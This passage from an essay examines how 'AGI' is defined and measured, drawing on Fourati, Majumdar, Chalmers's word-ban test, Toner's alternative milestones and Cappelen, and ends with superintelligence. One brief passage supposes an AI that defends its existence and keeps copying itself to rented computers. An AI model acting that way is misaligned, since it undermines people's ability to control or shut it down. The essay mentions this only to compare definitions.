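Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. Other averages give low scores more weight. For scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 40. Fourati combines the results from a range of such averages into one number. GPT-5 gets 58 by the ordinary average (a point more than in the table) and 24 by the combined measure.

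That 24 is no more reliable than the 57. The stricter averages drop to zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for storing memories with one millionth of the full score. If he had used one hundredth instead, the combined measure would have been about 36. No test could distinguish a memory that is a millionth as good as a person's from one that is a hundredth as good.

These choices affect the scores of systems that fall short of full marks, but a system with full marks in all ten abilities gets 100 however anyone weights or averages them. So the definition is better for deciding whether a system is AGI than for measuring how far it is from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

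The philosopher Peter Strawson raised a more basic objection to Carnap's method, which was that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is confused, and disappear once people state them exactly. His reply doesn't help an accountant who asks when AGI will arrive because she wants to know whether she will still have a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system could reach 100 and she still wouldn't know. For her question they have a separate term, "Replacement AI", meaning an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

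### One definition for everyone?

A better test would not solve the accountant's problem. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim to have built AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the possible tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use.

If a definition requires success on 90 per cent of tasks, two offices with different work can correctly disagree about whether the same assistant meets it. Suppose the assistant handles 98 per cent of emails correctly and 60 per cent of spreadsheets. It passes in an office where nine tasks in ten are emails, because it succeeds 94 per cent of the time, but fails in an office with equal numbers of emails and spreadsheets, where it succeeds 79 per cent of the time.

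Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI, but the proof works only for larger changes. It adds tasks that the system can't do, and their share must be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent, making another 1 per cent of its work impossible would raise its failure rate to about 2 per cent, which is still well within the limit.

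A word can be relative and still be useful. "Tall" needs a comparison group, but people can usually tell from the conversation which one the speaker means. "AGI" is harder to interpret because headlines rarely specify the tasks, the measure of success or the budget.

Aguilera Briones reaches a similar conclusion by considering what definitions are for. A court deciding whether a contract's conditions have been met needs a definition that rival experts would apply in the same way. A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous system spreads should prefer one that sometimes triggers too early, just as people tolerate a smoke alarm that goes off when they make toast. A forecaster needs one that follows measurable trends. An exact definition tailored to one of them would serve the others badly, which fits Carnap's view that one loose concept can have several exact successors.

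Aguilera Briones also thinks "AGI" shares several, though not necessarily all, features of Gallie's essentially contested concepts, and predicts that more evidence about what systems can do won't end the argument by itself. In a demonstration using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks held under only one of five families of definitions, the one based on performance. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the demonstration illustrates the prediction more than it tests it. The prediction is plausible for systems with uneven abilities, like today's. It would probably fail for a machine that met every definition, because people using different definitions would then agree that it was AGI.

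If no definition can suit everybody, it matters who chooses one. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the result, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules later. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 addressed only who certifies the result.

### Banning the word for one conversation

People who only want to understand each other can stop using the word for the rest of their conversation. They don't need a definition that suits everybody.

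In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means. In his first example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. His friends agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, but argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

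Most disputes are harder to diagnose, because people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsehood would settle the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was about more than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

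If astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they still disagree on. They may disagree about whether scientific terms should follow tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count that kind of disagreement because it bears on Pluto only through the meaning of "planet".

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended much the same ban in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they can't say "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that nobody has an auditory experience, which can both be true. If they started arguing about "acoustic vibrations", they could ban that term too and talk about pressure waves.

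Suppose Joan and Victor run a small translation agency. Joan says that AGI already exists, and Victor says it is decades away. They agree to stop using the term. Joan points out that one model can translate contracts, write programs and explain tax rules, and Victor accepts that. Victor says no model can repair the agency's boiler, and Joan accepts that too. So far, they seem to disagree only about what "AGI" means.

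Then Joan says a current model could run the agency's payroll for a year without anybody checking it. Victor is sure it would make a serious mistake by March. This is a disagreement about the model, and they could begin to settle it by giving the model last year's records and counting the errors.

Whether the payroll question is part of Victor and Joan's original dispute depends on what they would say after the test. If Victor would call a model AGI if it passed, and Joan would stop calling it AGI if it failed, they were arguing about unsupervised work. But Joan might still call a model that failed AGI because of the range of things it can do. In that case they had a verbal dispute about "AGI" and a real one about payroll, and only the second affects their staff.

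When each side already has a definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two numbered terms. Joan's "AGI-1" could mean a system that does a wide range of tasks, and Victor's "AGI-2" could mean one that can do any job in the agency. They can then agree that AGI-1 exists and AGI-2 doesn't, and discuss which should affect their hiring.

Carnap split the word "confirm" into two senses. Evidence can confirm a theory by making it likely, or just by making it more likely than it was before. A positive test for a rare disease might raise the probability that a patient has it from one in a thousand to one in eleven, which confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first. Some philosophers had mixed principles that hold for one sense with principles that hold for the other, and ended up proving that every statement confirms every other.

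Chalmers points out that banning a word may leave people without the vocabulary to state a real disagreement. If "good" is the only moral word in a language, people who ban it can't say what they are arguing about. The same could happen to someone who thinks AGI requires consciousness, because there may be no simpler words to explain what consciousness is.

Banning the word also doesn't help when something depends on the word itself. Chalmers mentions laws, contracts and promises, as well as words like "terrorism" whose associations affect how people treat anyone labeled with them. Under the old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, lawyers could have banned "AGI" from their discussions and agreed about everything a system could do, but they would still have had to decide whether it was AGI.

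### Naming the milestone instead

Joan and Victor have an afternoon to work out what they mean, but a speaker addressing strangers has to choose better words at the start.

Toner finds that people use "AGI" mainly to make two kinds of prediction. One is that AI has a long way to go, for which she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The other is that the world will change fundamentally at some point. For this, she advises naming the point and explaining why it would matter, and she offers four candidates for that point. The table adds the "automated coder", a nearer milestone used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

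| Milestone | Why it might matter | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder: can do all of an AI company's coding | The company could develop AI faster, without human programmers | Whether people who only review the code still count as coding |
| Fully automated AI research and development | AI could improve itself very rapidly | Whether people who choose the research goals still count as doing research |
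| AI as adaptable as humans | People could lose their jobs permanently | Which humans, and how much time and data the AI may use |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI could do without people altogether | How long it must last, and whether it may start with factories that people built |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People would have to treat it differently | Which test to use, since nobody has an agreed one |

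None of these milestones is exact. "As adaptable as humans" is close to Chollet's definition of AGI, so people will probably still argue about whether to measure efficiency in moves, money or prior reading. The last milestone is the loosest, and it joins two criteria with "or".

The other three are clearer than "AGI" because each concerns one kind of ability, and because the reason for naming it helps decide doubtful cases. For example, Toner cares about self-sufficiency because a self-sufficient AI could do without people. A system that still needs people to mine the copper for its power cables couldn't, so it isn't self-sufficient. Doubtful cases of "AGI" can't be decided this way, because people want to know about it for many different reasons.

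Similar names can still refer to different milestones. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, describes self-sufficiency as something a population of AIs might achieve together. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Self-Sustaining AI" as a single AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A program that earned money online and kept copying itself to rented computers might meet their definition as long as people kept the power stations running, but it would not be self-sufficient in Toner's sense because it would need those people.

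A clear milestone can also come too late. If AI did nine tenths of the work in AI research instantly, and people did the last tenth at their usual speed, research could go ten times as fast. Governments waiting for full automation would miss the change they were worried about, because AI's abilities would be jagged even within a single profession.

Toner quotes Cotra's complaint that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people interpret them in very different ways. Toner therefore recommends describing vivid outcomes, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Engineers can measure energy output, and tenfold growth is clearly different from a better chatbot. But a government would have to prepare before such an outcome, so it would need earlier milestones too.

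### Giving the word up

In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that we should stop using the word "democracy". He thinks we should abandon a word when it is defective and we can easily do better. In his view, "democracy" is defective because it means nothing, and we can easily do better because more specific terms are available.

Toner thinks it is time to move on from "AGI". She has a good case under Cappelen's second condition, since she offers a substitute for each of the main uses she identifies. The first condition is harder to meet because "AGI" isn't meaningless (it still excludes spam filters, for example) and is defective mainly in announcements, headlines and contracts.

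Correcting executives who stretch the word "AGI" is hard because the word never had one original definition. A researcher who corrected Huang by citing OpenAI's charter would soon have to explain why she hadn't cited Chollet. This weakens one argument for keeping the word, which is that people shouldn't give up a useful distinction because others abuse it. The argument works better for "free speech", which nobody wants to stop talking about even though politicians sometimes describe any criticism of themselves as an attack on it.

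People can also distinguish narrow from general systems without the word "AGI". Toner notes that people began to say "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for systems like ChatGPT, and jokes that this is "obviously a totally different thing". European Union law now has rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply whether or not anyone thinks those models match people. But the public then has to tell apart two terms that sound almost the same.

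People can stop using "AGI" in new claims, but they can't abolish the term, because it is already in OpenAI's charter, the names of conferences and years of forecasts. Anyone who reads those needs to know what the writers meant. Toner doesn't expect people to stop making new claims with it overnight, though she thinks it very likely that talk of when we will "reach AGI" will sound outdated in ten years.

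### Superintelligence

Toner suggests that people who want a single word for AI far beyond today's use "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than humans in most or all ways. She admits that this term is fuzzy too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the word to communicate.

One reader who shared her view of "AGI" disagreed about this, arguing that superintelligence isn't far away in domains where a computer can check the answers, because developers can let a model spend more computing power on each problem and keep the answers that pass. He accepted that these domains make up only a relatively small part of the economy.

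Being superhuman in some domains isn't enough to make a machine superintelligent. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, and nobody calls them superintelligent. But the objection shows that one side of the cloud is closer than the other. The invented jagged machine scores 160 in mathematics, 110 in its third-best ability and 40 in its worst, on a scale where a skilled person scores 100. If "far smarter" means 150 and the machine gains ten points a year in each ability, it reached that level in mathematics a year ago. It will reach it in most of its five abilities in four years and in all of them in eleven. "Most or all ways" therefore covers two dates seven years apart.

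Definitions of superintelligence already differ in other ways. Another of Toner's readers had always taken it to mean a system that does everything humanity can do at least as well as humanity does. A machine that only equalled humanity would meet that definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues require one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The same reader said bad and misleading definitions had begun to appear.

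"Superintelligence" would be difficult to define more precisely, because human test scores show where human level is but not how far above it a machine must be to qualify. Banning the word would work as well as banning "AGI" does. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2035 could start by saying what they expect a machine to do by then. But there is less reason to abandon the word than to abandon "AGI", at least for now. A minister who hears it can still tell that the speaker doesn't mean the chatbot on her phone, although she would need a more exact term to write a law.
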